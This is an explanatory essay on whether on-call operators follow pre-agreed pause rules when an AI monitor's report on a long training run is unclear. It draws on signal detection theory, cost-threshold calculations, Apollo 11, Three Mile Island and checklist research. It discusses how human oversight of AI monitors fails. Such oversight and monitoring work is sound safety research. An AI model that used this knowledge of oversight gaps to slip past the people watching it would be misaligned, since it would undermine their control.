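# Whether operators keep to procedures agreed in advance when an AI monitor's report is unclear

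## The situation, the terms and the state of the evidence

Some operations, such as incubating laboratory samples or training an AI model, run for days or weeks with nobody at the controls. Software monitors them, and someone on call can stop them. Increasingly, that software is an AI system that reads the logs and writes a short status report. Careful teams also agree before the start what they will do if something looks wrong, because they expect a decision made calmly in advance to be better than one made in the middle of the night. Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has only partly answered whether people follow these agreements when the AI system's report is neither an alarm nor an all-clear.

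### A fourteen-day run

Suppose a laboratory starts a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, at six on a Monday evening. The run should take fourteen days. An AI monitor checks it and sends a status report every ten minutes, for a total of 2,016 reports. One person is on call. Before the run started, the team wrote down one instruction: "If you cannot confirm the state of the run, pause it."

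Almost all of the reports will be routine, but report 1,203, which arrives at 2:30 a.m. on the Wednesday of the second week, is unclear. Memory use is normal and the processors are busy, but the newest log entry is forty minutes old. The report includes the monitor's assessment that the log is probably just slow to write and the run is probably healthy. It neither identifies a fault nor confirms that the run is making progress. The person on call has to choose what to do, and the options include going back to sleep.

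The setting is plausible. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), an account of building the Apertus language models, describes keeping training stable for weeks to months on up to 4,096 graphics processors. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) reports that a system in which a language model plans and launches experiments ran continuously for more than thirty days. According to The Rundown AI's account of a September 2026 OpenAI report, AI agents at the company now do more troubleshooting and monitoring of research runs.

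*Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026) describes the closest match, a fly laboratory's camera instrument that records fruit flies as they develop and has an AI agent attached. One run began on 5 June 2026 and lasted 26 days, storing about 3,580 images, or roughly one every ten minutes. The agent was offline for eleven of those days, but image capture continued because the builders had by then separated it from the agent. They did so after work on an unrelated dashboard stopped a service that capture relied on. Nothing restarted the service, and the series lost 51 hours before anyone noticed. At the reporting rate in the fourteen-day example, a gap of that length would mean 306 consecutive missing reports.

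There is also reason to expect that a monitor will often be unsure. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested how well language models predict failures in training runs, using 100 runs that failed and 200 healthy ones. When the failure was still a tenth of the run's budget away, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.67 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one failing run and one healthy run, it would rate the failing one as riskier about two times in three. Boosted decision trees, a conventional statistical method, scored 0.65. A monitor with this accuracy that never hedged would be overstating its certainty. However, predicting a failure is harder than telling whether a run is alive now, so these figures are only an indirect guide to how often the monitor in the example would hedge.

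### The terms

A *pre-committed rule* is a written instruction, agreed before the operation starts, to take a stated action when a stated condition is met. In the example, the operator must pause the run if they cannot confirm its state. Pausing puts the run in a *safe state*, one in which the team can hold it at acceptable risk. Training runs suit this fairly well because they can save their progress and resume, and the Apertus engineers built for controlled shutdowns and predictable recovery. An *interlock* is a device that automatically carries out or blocks an action when a condition is met. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes something close to an interlock, software that pauses a task when it needs a human and messages the team that owns it. The fourteen-day run has no such device, so the operator has to carry out the pause.

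An *unclear report* is a status report that neither confirms normal running nor identifies a fault. The term includes reports that are marked "uncertain", contradictory, stale or missing. Missing reports are the easiest to overlook because no message arrives to alert the operator.

*Adherence* means doing what the pre-committed rule says, within the time it allows, when its condition is met. It does not depend on the result. An operator who pauses at report 1,203 has adhered even if the run turns out to be healthy, while one who goes back to sleep has not, even if the run finishes without problems. A team that judges its operators by outcomes will confuse whether they followed the rule with whether the rule was sensible.

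*Automation bias* is using an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define it slightly differently, as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Their definition presupposes that someone knows how much reliance is too much, and nobody knows that when a report is unclear. The term also appears in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Such awareness is much weaker than a rule about what to do. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act names no other psychological bias.

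Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An *omission error* is a failure to act because the automated system did not prompt it, and a *commission error* is following the system's wrong advice. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less than its known reliability warrants, so someone who skims a report after 899 accurate ones may be behaving reasonably. In the interviews behind *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who work with AI agents described adjusting their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Much of this is sensible, but some accounts indicated that checking could decline without the person noticing at the time, which is more worrying when someone has to monitor a system for a long period.

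The remaining two terms come from Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, which distinguishes two responses to a warning system. *Compliance* is acting when the monitor signals a problem, and *reliance* is not acting when it signals none. Compliance makes sense to the extent that the monitor's alarms are usually right, and reliance makes sense to the extent that there is usually no problem when it is silent.

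Report 1,203 fits none of these pairs neatly. If the run has in fact crashed, going back to sleep is a commission error if the operator took "probably healthy" as advice, but an omission error if they took it as the absence of an alarm. It is also unclear whether doing nothing counts as reliance, because the monitor has signalled neither a problem nor the lack of one. In practice, the rule settles the matter in advance by requiring action on every unclear report.

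### From the report to the pause

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a general framework for human oversight of AI systems. It divides oversight into monitoring and intervening, and treats monitoring as a signal detection task in which the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to justify intervening.

Signal detection theory separates two parts of what people call "alertness": sensitivity, which is how well an overseer can tell trouble from health, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the overseer requires before acting. Let H be the share of real problems on which the overseer acts, and F the share of healthy moments on which the overseer acts. In the usual version of the theory, sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F) and the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A low c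 means that a little evidence is enough. Better instruments and training can raise d′. A pre-committed rule leaves d′ unchanged and fixes c in advance at a low value, so that doubt alone is enough reason to act. An operator who decides to wait for one more report raises the criterion but can still tell trouble from health as well as before.

According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervening requires an overseer who is able to act and an action that is feasible in the circumstances. They also note that policy can set the intervention in advance or the overseer can work it out on the spot. A pre-committed rule is an intervention set in advance, and it also requires the overseer to recognise when the rule's condition has been met. There are therefore five steps from report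 to action: notice the report, understand it, recognise that the rule applies, decide, and act in time.

The simplest way operators can fail to follow the procedure is by not reading the report, or not noticing that it never arrived. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one agent request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. Status reports require even less of operators than approval requests do, and 1,202 of them came before this one.

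An operator may read the report and still misunderstand the situation. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI agents on real research tasks, describes a case much like report 1,203. An agent was watching a training job whose log file had stopped growing at 12:57. It noticed the stuck timestamp but reasoned that memory use had risen, so the next stage was probably under way and the file "may be buffered". It kept waiting, although the job had crashed. In another case, an agent sent more than 55 monitoring messages over at least ten minutes while the log repeated a single line. These agents were watching their own jobs with no human on call, but an operator who reads only a monitor's summary inherits the monitor's mistakes. *ResearchGym* also warns that a job can show full processor use while stuck in a loop. A monitor that checks only that the process is alive, as the one in *Deep Researcher Agent*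 does during training to save money, could miss this.

An operator's failure to recognise that the agreed instruction applies is harder to notice, because from outside it looks like competent troubleshooting. The operator understands that the log is stale, opens a dashboard and asks the monitor for more detail, but never thinks of the instruction. The team may have pictured "cannot confirm" as a blank screen, when the monitor actually produced a fluent paragraph containing the word "probably". Engineers can automate some of this recognition. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), a process-safety paper, suggests adding software that flags an AI estimate as potentially unreliable when it falls in a region of high uncertainty.

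The operator then has to decide what to do, and knows that the rule applies but argues against following it: a pause will take hours, the project is already late, and the monitor's own estimate is that nothing is wrong. Human factors researchers call one form of this *plan continuation*, which means carrying on with the current plan after the conditions for changing it have been met. For its own setting, the hydrogen paper instead advises operators to trigger a safety barrier when an estimate is highly uncertain. It argues that this adds no risk because an independent emergency shutdown system backs up the operator, but the person watching the training run has no such system.

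Finally, an operator can make the right decision but act on it late, for example because the laptop is in another room or the account lacks permission to pause the job. Gaube and colleagues say an overseer needs authority, skill and willingness, among other things, and that people who share the duty also need to coordinate. When they applied their framework to a hiring system and wrote down the roles, they found a risk that responsibility would dissipate between two formally designated overseers.

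Because the steps come in series, small chances of failure at each one add up. If an operator completed each step 95% of the time, independently of the others, they would complete all five about 77% of the time. Real steps are not independent, since a tired operator does worse at all of them, so this figure is an illustration rather than a prediction.

### Ignoring the monitor, and obeying it instead of the rule

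Suppose the team finds on Wednesday morning that the run crashed in the night and nobody paused it. The operator may have ignored the monitor, either by sleeping through the report or by dismissing it unread because the last dozen odd-looking reports had been false alarms. Or the operator may have read the report carefully, seen "probably healthy", and followed that opinion instead of the rule. The run's log would be the same in both cases.

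*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two related terms from human factors research. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, and disuse is neglect of it, often caused by false alarms. Dismissing a monitor's reports unread is disuse. Following the monitor's guess instead of the written instruction is a kind of misuse, though an unusual one, because the guess was not presented as certain.

Teams often use a heading like "the operator did not respond" both for operators who didn't read the report and for those who read it and left the run alone because it said "probably healthy". But a remedy for one failure can worsen the other. Training operators to take the monitor more seriously should help with unread reports, but it may also make "probably healthy" more persuasive. Mitchell and colleagues mention a related effect, anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision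 if they see it before forming their own. To tell the failures apart, a team needs a record of whether and when the operator opened the report, and what reason the operator gave for leaving the run alone.

### What researchers have tested

No published experiment appears to combine the three parts of the example: a rule agreed in advance, an unclear report from an AI monitor, and a watch that lasts for days. The evidence comes from cockpits, process-control simulators, hospitals and AI laboratories, each covering part of the question.

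Cockpit research is the best source on whether people keep to agreed procedures, because it studies trained crews who have written procedures. In most of these studies, however, the automation is not AI and does not produce hedged prose. In process-control simulators, participants supervise a simulated plant with a decision aid. This is close to the operator's job, but the sessions last hours at most. Hospital studies involve real experts and real AI advice, but the experts usually judge one case after another, with no long quiet stretch and often no binding instruction. Work from AI laboratories has the right kind of monitor and runs of the right length, but tests such as *ResearchGym* and *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* measure the AI system and leave out the person on call.

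The oversight literature does not supply the missing evidence. Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis to see whether people could use it to document who oversees what. They did not measure whether overseers acted when they should have. Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that prolonged use of AI systems wears down the abilities oversight needs, but they base this on studies of other tasks.

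Results vary with who takes part, even for automation bias, the best-studied part of this question. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online crowd workers for tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The effect was much weaker or absent when domain experts did tasks from their own work. This is mildly encouraging for an engineer who knows the run well, although an engineer just woken by the phone is in a worse position than a specialist already working on a case.

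The effect of a deadline is even harder to predict. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that people relied more on automation under time pressure in some experiments and less in others. A rule that gives the operator twenty minutes to pause the run could therefore make them more or less likely to follow the monitor's opinion.

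## Writing a rule that covers an unclear report

Suppose the team in the fourteen-day example had instead written: "If the run is healthy, leave it alone. If it has failed, pause it." A training run is always either working or not, but the operator sees only a report about it, and report 1,203 matches neither half of the instruction. The operator has to decide which half fits better, and the monitor has already guessed "probably healthy". Under a two-way rule, the operator can end up following the monitor's guess in every case the team did not think about.

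Pilots have faced the same gap with ordinary instruments. Burian, in *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, compared what checklist writers expect with what crews do, using interviews with more than 50 crew members, simulator sessions and incident reports. In one of her cases, from March 2000, a Boeing 737 was climbing through 1,000 feet when two alerts indicated that the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. The captain went through the emergency and abnormal checklists and found none that applied. The weather was good and the crew returned safely to the airport, where mechanics found damage to a vane that supplied data to the captain's displays. Burian accepts that nobody can foresee every failure, but she wants checklist writers to work through what happens when wrong information reaches an aircraft's computers. As early as 1920, US Air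 Service checklists included the line "do not trust any altitude instrument", according to Degani and Wiener (1990) in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*.

A team can write a rule that covers unclear reports without listing every possible fault by defining "normal" narrowly, as something the operator can see, and treating everything else as unconfirmed. For the training run, "normal" might mean that the log shows a training step completed in the last twenty minutes and that no other reading contradicts it. A stale log or a contradictory report fails this test. A missing report fails it too, provided that the rule applies at set times, because a rule triggered only by certain words in a report can't apply when no report arrives.

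### The parts of a complete rule

The team's instruction, "If you cannot confirm the state of the run, pause it", covers unclear reports, but it omits much of what the operator needs at 2:30 a.m. A complete rule has six parts: a trigger, a time limit, an action, the person who acts, the checks that person may make first, and the person who may waive the rule.

The trigger should be hard to mistake for something else. Burian describes crews in simulators who saw a low oil pressure alert and ran the Low Oil Pressure checklist, when the pressure had fallen because the engine had stopped. She suggests that checklists direct crews to further cues that separate similar situations. "The newest log entry is more than twenty minutes old" is a better trigger than "you cannot confirm the state", because two operators looking at the same screen would agree on whether it is true. The operator also has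 to be able to find the rule. In 1980, all 301 people on board Saudi Arabian Airlines flight 163 died after a fire. The crew had spent several minutes looking for a cargo fire checklist in the "Abnormal" section of their handbook, and never found it because it was in the "Emergency" section.

The time limit has to be based on how fast the harm develops, and the steps have to fit within it. Canadian investigators estimated that the smoke and fire checklists on Swissair flight 111 could have taken thirty minutes or more, but the aircraft crashed about twenty minutes after the crew first noticed an odd smell. Some steps also need a minimum wait. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that some written procedures for a simulated chemical plant gave no exact waiting time after a control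 action, and participants were tempted to react again immediately. An operator who restarts a logging service needs to know how long to wait before deciding that the restart has failed.

The rule should give the exact command for the action and a next step in case the command doesn't work. Burian found that few emergency checklists include guidance for when their steps don't work. In 2000, the crew of Alaska Airlines flight 261 completed every relevant checklist and still had trouble with the stabilizer. They kept troubleshooting, which appears to have made the aircraft harder to control, and it crashed. The action in the training-run rule could be to try the pause command once and, if the job is still running after five minutes, call the cluster's administrator.

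Everyone also needs to know whose job it is to act. Keyser, who handled comments on NASA's mission rules for the first Moon landing, later wrote that a failure to act because nobody had clear authority "can be just as disastrous as the wrong action". Under those rules, the *Apollo 11 Final Flight Mission Rules* (1969), the launch director and the flight director shared responsibility for requesting an abort from liftoff until the rocket cleared the launch tower. After that, ground control passed entirely to the flight director. In an on-call rota, authority can become unclear at every shift change, when each of two people can reasonably think the other is responsible for the run.

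Permitted checks are harder to specify, because some checking is useful. Burian reports that crews in simulators often troubleshot before opening a checklist. Sometimes this helped them identify the checklist they needed, but at other times they were doing the steps from memory. A rule can name the useful checks, for example by allowing the operator to open the raw log and query the machine directly, once each, within the time limit. Naming who may waive the rule also makes clear whether the operator can do so alone.

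### How much doubt is enough to stop

A trigger broad enough to catch every unclear report will sometimes pause a healthy run, so the team has to decide how much doubt justifies a stop. Let p be the chance that the run has a fault, given everything the operator has seen. Let S be the cost of a needless stop and L the cost of running on with a fault. Stopping wastes S only if the run is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p)S. Running on loses L only if there is a fault, so its expected cost is pL. Stopping is cheaper when

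pL > (1 − p)S, or equivalently p > S/(S + L).

If running on with a fault is as bad as stopping needlessly, the operator should stop once a fault is more likely than not. If running on with a fault is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to a 10% chance of a fault. If it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%. The worse it is to run on with a fault than to stop needlessly, the less evidence the operator should need before stopping, and a team can use this comparison to choose the criterion from signal detection theory.

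The following figures for the fourteen-day run are invented to show how the calculation works. At any given report, there is a 0.1% chance that the run has a fault. The monitor gives an unclear report 50% of the time when the run is faulty and 2% of the time when it is healthy. Out of 100,000 reports, 100 would come from a faulty run, and 50 of those would be unclear. The other 99,900 would come from a healthy run, and 1,998 of those would be unclear. So about 2.4% of the unclear reports (50 out of 2,048) would come from a faulty run.

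On these figures, an operator who thinks the run in report 1,203 is probably fine is right, because the chance that it is healthy is more than 97%. If L is a hundred times S, the operator should pause it anyway, because the 2.4% chance that it is unhealthy is above the threshold of 1%. People may find this the hardest part of such a rule to accept at night. The monitor's "probably healthy" does not conflict with the instruction to pause, because the instruction also takes into account how bad each mistake would be.

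Over 2,016 reports, the rule would pause the run about 41 times, and about 40 of those stops would be needless. Under the assumed costs, the rule is still worthwhile, because the needless stops would cost 40S, while running on through the one real fault would cost about 100S. However, about fourteen of the stops would fall in the eight hours when the operator is normally asleep, or roughly one every night. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that an operator who has got up for nothing on thirteen nights might not get up on the fourteenth.

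The answer also depends on figures that a team will rarely know well. If healthy runs produced unclear reports 5% of the time instead of 2%, one unclear report would mean a 1% chance of a fault, almost exactly at the threshold. So a rule that is right for one monitor can be wrong for another that gives unclear reports slightly more often. Teams can at least count how often their monitor gave unclear reports during runs that turned out to be healthy. The rate during faults is harder to estimate because faults are rare. In its Apollo rules, NASA underlined unconfirmed numbers until the responsible part of the agency had confirmed them.

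### Waiting for a second report

A team can avoid most needless stops by requiring two unclear reports in a row before stopping. In the example, an unclear report is 25 times as likely from a faulty run as from a healthy one (50% against 2%), so each one multiplies the odds of a fault by 25. The odds start at 1 to 999. They rise to about 1 to 40 after one unclear report and about 1 to 1.6 after two, or about a 38% chance of a fault. A healthy run produces two in a row only 0.04% of the time, so the operator can expect about one needless stop in the fortnight.

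Waiting for a second unclear report in a row delays the operator's response by at least ten minutes and means that the operator misses some faults. On a faulty run, the report after an unclear one is unclear only half the time. If it looks normal, the operator goes back to bed with the fault still there. If the fault persists, later reports give the operator more chances to catch it. Getting two unclear reports in a row takes an average of four more reports, or forty minutes, after the first unclear one.

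Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how quickly the damage builds up. The table compares the options, still using invented figures, with L at 100 times S. It assumes that faulty runs produce no clear alarms, though such alarms would make waiting safer.

| Rule for unclear reports | Needless stops in the run | Expected cost over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0 | about 101S |
| Stop at one | about 40 | about 40S |
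| Stop at two in a row, if the loss builds evenly over eight hours | about 1 | about 9S |
| Stop at two in a row, if a fault costs L in full whenever the next report looks normal | about 1 | about 51S |

A training run usually resembles the case where the loss builds evenly, because a crashed job mostly wastes computing time. In that case, waiting for a second report is clearly better than stopping at the first. An incubator that is overheating its samples may be closer to the bottom row, where waiting does more harm than all the needless stops it avoids.

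All of this assumes that the reports are independent, meaning that once the run's true state is fixed, one unclear report makes the next no more likely to be unclear. This may be false. If the log in report 1,203 is forty minutes old because a disk is slow, it will probably be fifty minutes old at the next report. Suppose that after any unclear report the next one is unclear half the time, whether the run is healthy or faulty. The second unclear report then adds no information, and waiting for it only delays the pause by ten minutes. The chance of a fault stays at 2.4%, and a healthy run would produce about 20 pairs of consecutive unclear reports over the fortnight instead of one.

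Dependence can also help the operator. If a crash that makes one report unclear also makes every later one unclear, while reports on healthy runs remain independent, two unclear reports in a row raise the chance of a fault to about 56%. A team is unlikely to know which kind of dependence it has, so it is safer to get the second piece of evidence from another source, for example by checking whether the run has saved new progress to a different disk. NASA's Apollo rules similarly required ground controllers, where possible, to base any request to abort during flight on two independent indications of the failure.

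### Checking until something passes

Repeating a permitted check until it passes can similarly make a wrong answer more likely, even though the operator may feel more careful with each test. Suppose a faulty network card passes a connection test 30% of the time. An operator who runs the test once has a 30% chance of wrongly clearing the card. If the operator runs it up to three times and accepts the first pass, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

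The remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and count the card as faulty if it fails any of them. A faulty card would pass all three tests only 2.7% of the time. A healthy card that passes each test 98% of the time would pass all three about 94% of the time, so the stricter version causes few extra stops. These figures also assume that the test results are independent. If a faulty card gives the same result every time, the chance of wrongly clearing it stays at 30% however often the test is repeated.

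The two-in-a-row rule has a mild form of this problem, because a single normal-looking report resets the count. A team can reduce it by requiring evidence of progress for a reset, such as a newly completed step in the log, rather than accepting a report that merely omits the earlier warning.

### The alarm list for Apollo 11

NASA's controllers had to write rules for missions in which stopping could itself have severe consequences. The stated aim of the Apollo 11 rules was to "minimize the amount of real-time rationalization" when something went wrong. Each specific rule had four columns: the condition or malfunction, the phase of the mission, the ruling, and a space for cues and notes. The phase column matters because the same fault can call for different actions at different times. In a training run, for instance, how much work a crash destroys depends on how long ago the run last saved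 its progress.

The rules also required more evidence when stopping had more serious consequences. Before launch, any of several named officials could request a hold in the countdown for a problem in their own area, and controllers could call one just to investigate the loss of an essential reading. An abort in flight normally needed two indications. NASA doesn't quantify these consequences in the document, but the threshold formula would produce the same pattern, since S is small for a hold and very large for an abort.

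Other provisions dealt with doubtful readings. If the spacecraft's instruments and the ground's telemetry disagreed, the spacecraft's reading took precedence, as long as its instruments were adequate and working. The 737 crew looked for an instruction like this and did not find one. NASA also stated that its limits were the vehicle's actual limits, with no allowance for time delays or instrument errors. Without such a statement, people may add a safety margin to a number that already includes one, or assume a margin that isn't there.

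Even so, the controllers had not prepared for alarms from the lunar module's computer. According to a magazine article reposted in the forum thread *Apollo 11*, an alarm went off during a simulated descent eleven days before launch. Steve Bales, the guidance controller, did not know what it meant and called an abort. "Something was going on we didn't understand, so I thought we should abort," he said later. His reasoning is close to the training team's instruction to pause whenever the operator cannot confirm the state of the run, and in the simulation it led to a needless abort. Dick Koos, who ran the simulations, told the controllers they should have checked whether guidance, navigation and the thrusters were still working, and considered aborting only if something else was wrong.

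Monash Lens' *Koos control* recounts that the flight director, Gene Kranz, then had Bales and his colleague Jack Garman go through every possible computer error and decide which ones required an abort. Garman wrote the results in pencil and kept the list under the Plexiglas on his console during the landing. NASA Office of Logic Design's *Computer Overload and The Apollo 11 Lunar Landing* (2005) includes the list. Fifteen days after the simulation, as Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin descended towards the Moon, their computer gave a 1202 alarm, which meant that it was overloaded and was dropping low-priority tasks. Five such alarms occurred during the descent, and the controllers let the landing continue.

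Although the controllers had the list, Bales recalls in Science Focus' *Apollo 11 Space Mission* that nobody really knew what was causing the problem and that his judgement was "based more on instinct than hard facts". According to the same account, the safety rules called for him to recommend an abort. The accounts are hard to reconcile fully. Most likely, the list allowed the controllers to continue if everything else was working, and Bales still had to judge within seconds whether it was, which is a much narrower question than what an unfamiliar alarm means.

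Keyser estimated that mission rules made prompt, preplanned action possible for 80% of the in-flight failures in the Apollo programme. He worked on the rules, so his estimate is not independent. But even on his figure, NASA had not prepared for one failure in five, despite an effort that few laboratories could match. A list of foreseen cases therefore needs a final entry that covers all other cases.

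A list for the training run might look like this. The times are invented.

| What the operator sees | Permitted check | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Newest log entry is more than 20 minutes old | Open the raw log once | Pause unless it shows a newly completed step |
| Monitor and log disagree | Read the raw log, which takes precedence | Pause unless it shows a step from the last 20 minutes |
| Report is marked "uncertain" with no reason given | Wait for the next report | Pause if that is also unclear |
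| No report for 20 minutes | Log in to the machine once | Pause unless it shows a newly completed step |
| Anything else that does not meet the definition of normal | None | Pause |

In every row, the person on call acts within twenty minutes of the trigger, and only the team lead may waive the rule. The last row applies only when no other row does. NASA similarly let a specific rule override a general one. With this list, the operator who receives report 1,203 opens the raw log, finds no entries from the last forty minutes, and pauses the run.

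### Wording and format

There is good evidence that people act on plans more reliably when the plans have an if-then form. Psychologists call such a plan an implementation intention: "If situation Y arises, I will do X." Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that the plan strongly links a cue to a response, so that the cue itself prompts the action. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.65, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations between the groups with and without such plans. If results follow a normal curve, the average person with an if-then plan did better than about 74% of people without one.

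A later meta-analysis covered 642 tests and found effect sizes between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. The low end is a modest benefit, equivalent to the average person with a plan doing better than about 61% of people without one. The effects were larger when the plan had an explicit if-then format, when participants were strongly motivated to reach the goal, and when they rehearsed the plan.

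Two differences probably reduce the benefit for operators. People in this research made plans for goals they already held, whereas an operator may have received the rule from someone else and may care more about finishing the run. The plans also depend on a recognisable cue, and "unclear" is a poor one. A specific trigger, such as the age of the newest log entry, should help. Saying the rule aloud at the start of each shift would be a quick way for operators to rehearse it, although nobody appears to have tested this on a similar watch.

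A trial with operating-theatre teams provides stronger evidence that written steps help. In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (2013), 17 teams from three institutions handled 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest. The teams missed 6% of the critical steps with the checklists and 23% without them. Every team did better with the checklists, and the risk of missing a step was 72% lower with them after adjustment for differences such as scenario, learning and fatigue.

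This randomised trial measured whether people carried out agreed steps, so it is more relevant to adherence than most of the available evidence. But a massive haemorrhage leaves little doubt that an emergency is under way. The trial shows that a written list helps people complete the right steps once they know they are in a crisis, but it did not test whether a list helps them decide that a doubtful case calls for action. The teams were also awake and working together, unlike one engineer with a phone at 2:30 a.m.

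It is less clear whether the rule should be on paper or on a screen. Degani and Wiener note that paper checklists in the cockpit do not mark which steps the pilot has finished or skipped, occupy a hand, and can be hard to read in dim light. Some newer aircraft open the matching checklist automatically, so the pilot does not have to find the right page. But *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures*, which compared paper and digital instructions with 46 participants, found that the paper group had slightly better awareness of the situation and preferred its format.

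In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided 92 people into four groups. Two groups used paper procedures, with or without colours that ranked the alarms by priority. The other two had ranked alarms and on-screen procedures, and one of these also had an AI system that recommended actions. After each of three scenarios, participants rated how helpful the procedures had been. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. In the second scenario, people with paper procedures rated them more highly if their alarms were ranked, which suggests that knowing which alarm to respond to matters at least as much as the format of the instructions. However, the ratings don't show whether participants followed the procedures.

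*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 chemical engineering students who used on-screen procedures with or without AI recommendations. The group with AI support responded faster and kept closer to the settings in the manual, but the consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. The AI group also scored lower on situational awareness, although the paper's abstract lists increased awareness among the benefits. Lower awareness may do little harm when the recommendation is correct, but it is a greater concern when the AI system's output is uncertain and the operator has to notice that something is missing.

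*Lessons Learnt* addresses adherence more directly. Participants who could not tell whether their actions were working often decided that they were not, and departed from the recommended steps. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone. The instruction was explicit and recent, but none of them followed it, because other alarms kept going off. The participants were mostly students with an hour's training, so experienced operators might keep to procedures more reliably.

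The AI system gave its recommendations alongside the written procedures, and participants who tried to follow both sometimes thought they conflicted. When that happened they stopped using the AI, although some participants turned to it when they didn't have time to work through the procedure. The engineer on call for the training run also has a written rule, a monitor that offers opinions, and little time to compare them. A rule for unclear reports should therefore specify which takes precedence. In the example, it would be enough to add "Pause even if the monitor's opinion is that the run is healthy."

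## What the AI monitor should report when it is unsure

An operator can use a list of triggers only if the report shows which trigger applies. The label "uncertain" is not enough, because an AI monitor can be unsure for several reasons that call for different checks. The table sorts these checks by the cause of the uncertainty.

| Cause | Example from the training run | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
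| Weak evidence | Each training step takes slightly longer than usual | More readings |
| Conflicting sensors | The job list shows the run as active, but the log contains an exit message | A third source, or a rule about which source takes precedence |
| Stale data | The newest log entry is forty minutes old | A fresh reading |
| Failed monitor | No report arrives, or every report repeats the same figures | A check that does not go through the monitor |
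| Command reported as a state | "Run paused", when the monitor knows only that someone sent the pause command | Evidence that the run has stopped |

If the monitor is unsure because the evidence is weak, waiting ten minutes may resolve the uncertainty, but waiting won't help if the monitor has failed. A monitor that reports why it is unsure therefore helps the operator avoid a useless check.

### The light at Three Mile Island

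Reporting that a command was carried out, when the monitor has evidence only that it was sent, is especially dangerous because the report looks clear. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the control system signaled the valve to close. The operators thought this meant the valve had closed, but the light didn't show the valve's actual position. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor core melted.

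The operators had other evidence. The pipe leading from the valve was hot, and a written procedure required them to close a backup valve if the pipe reached 130°F. It did, but they did not follow the procedure, partly because the pipe had so often been that hot in normal running. A leak had kept it hot for some time before the accident, so they had stopped treating a high reading as a sign of an open valve.

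The monitor in the fourteen-day example could make a similar mistake after the operator pauses the run. Its report should distinguish "pause command accepted at 2:41" from "no new step since 2:41, and the job has released its processors", because only the second describes the run itself. The operator should not go back to bed knowing only that the command was accepted.

### Two-state alarms

The simplest monitor raises an alarm only when its evidence passes a threshold. The operator can act on the alarm, ignore it or check it. This design cannot express doubt, so whoever sets the threshold decides whether doubtful cases raise an alarm. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, write that the threshold is typically low and that in some air traffic control systems well over half of the alarms may be false.

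Imperfect alarms can be better than none. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey gave participants in a flight simulation three tasks at once, with an alarm to help on one. The alarm's reliability ranged from 68.75% to 93.75% across four groups. All four did better on the supported task than a group without an alarm, and the group with the most reliable alarm did best.

The standard account of how errors change people's behaviour treats compliance and reliance separately. People comply less with alarms after false alarms, because they learn that an alarm often means nothing, and rely less on silence after misses, because they learn that it can hide a problem. The relevant measures are the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct) and the negative predictive value (the share of silences that are correct).

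*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a University of Michigan dissertation, tested part of this account with a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which people did one task manually while an imperfect aid helped them with another. For each percentage point by which the aid's positive predictive value (the share of its alarms that were correct) rose, the share of alarms that people obeyed without checking rose by about 0.74 points. The corresponding figure for silence was 0.89 points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

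People also checked more when the aid was worse. For each one-point fall in predictive value, they checked alarms about 0.52 points more and silences 0.90 points more. The larger increase for silences could mean that people are more sensitive to misses, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and the figures come from only three papers on alarms and two on silences.

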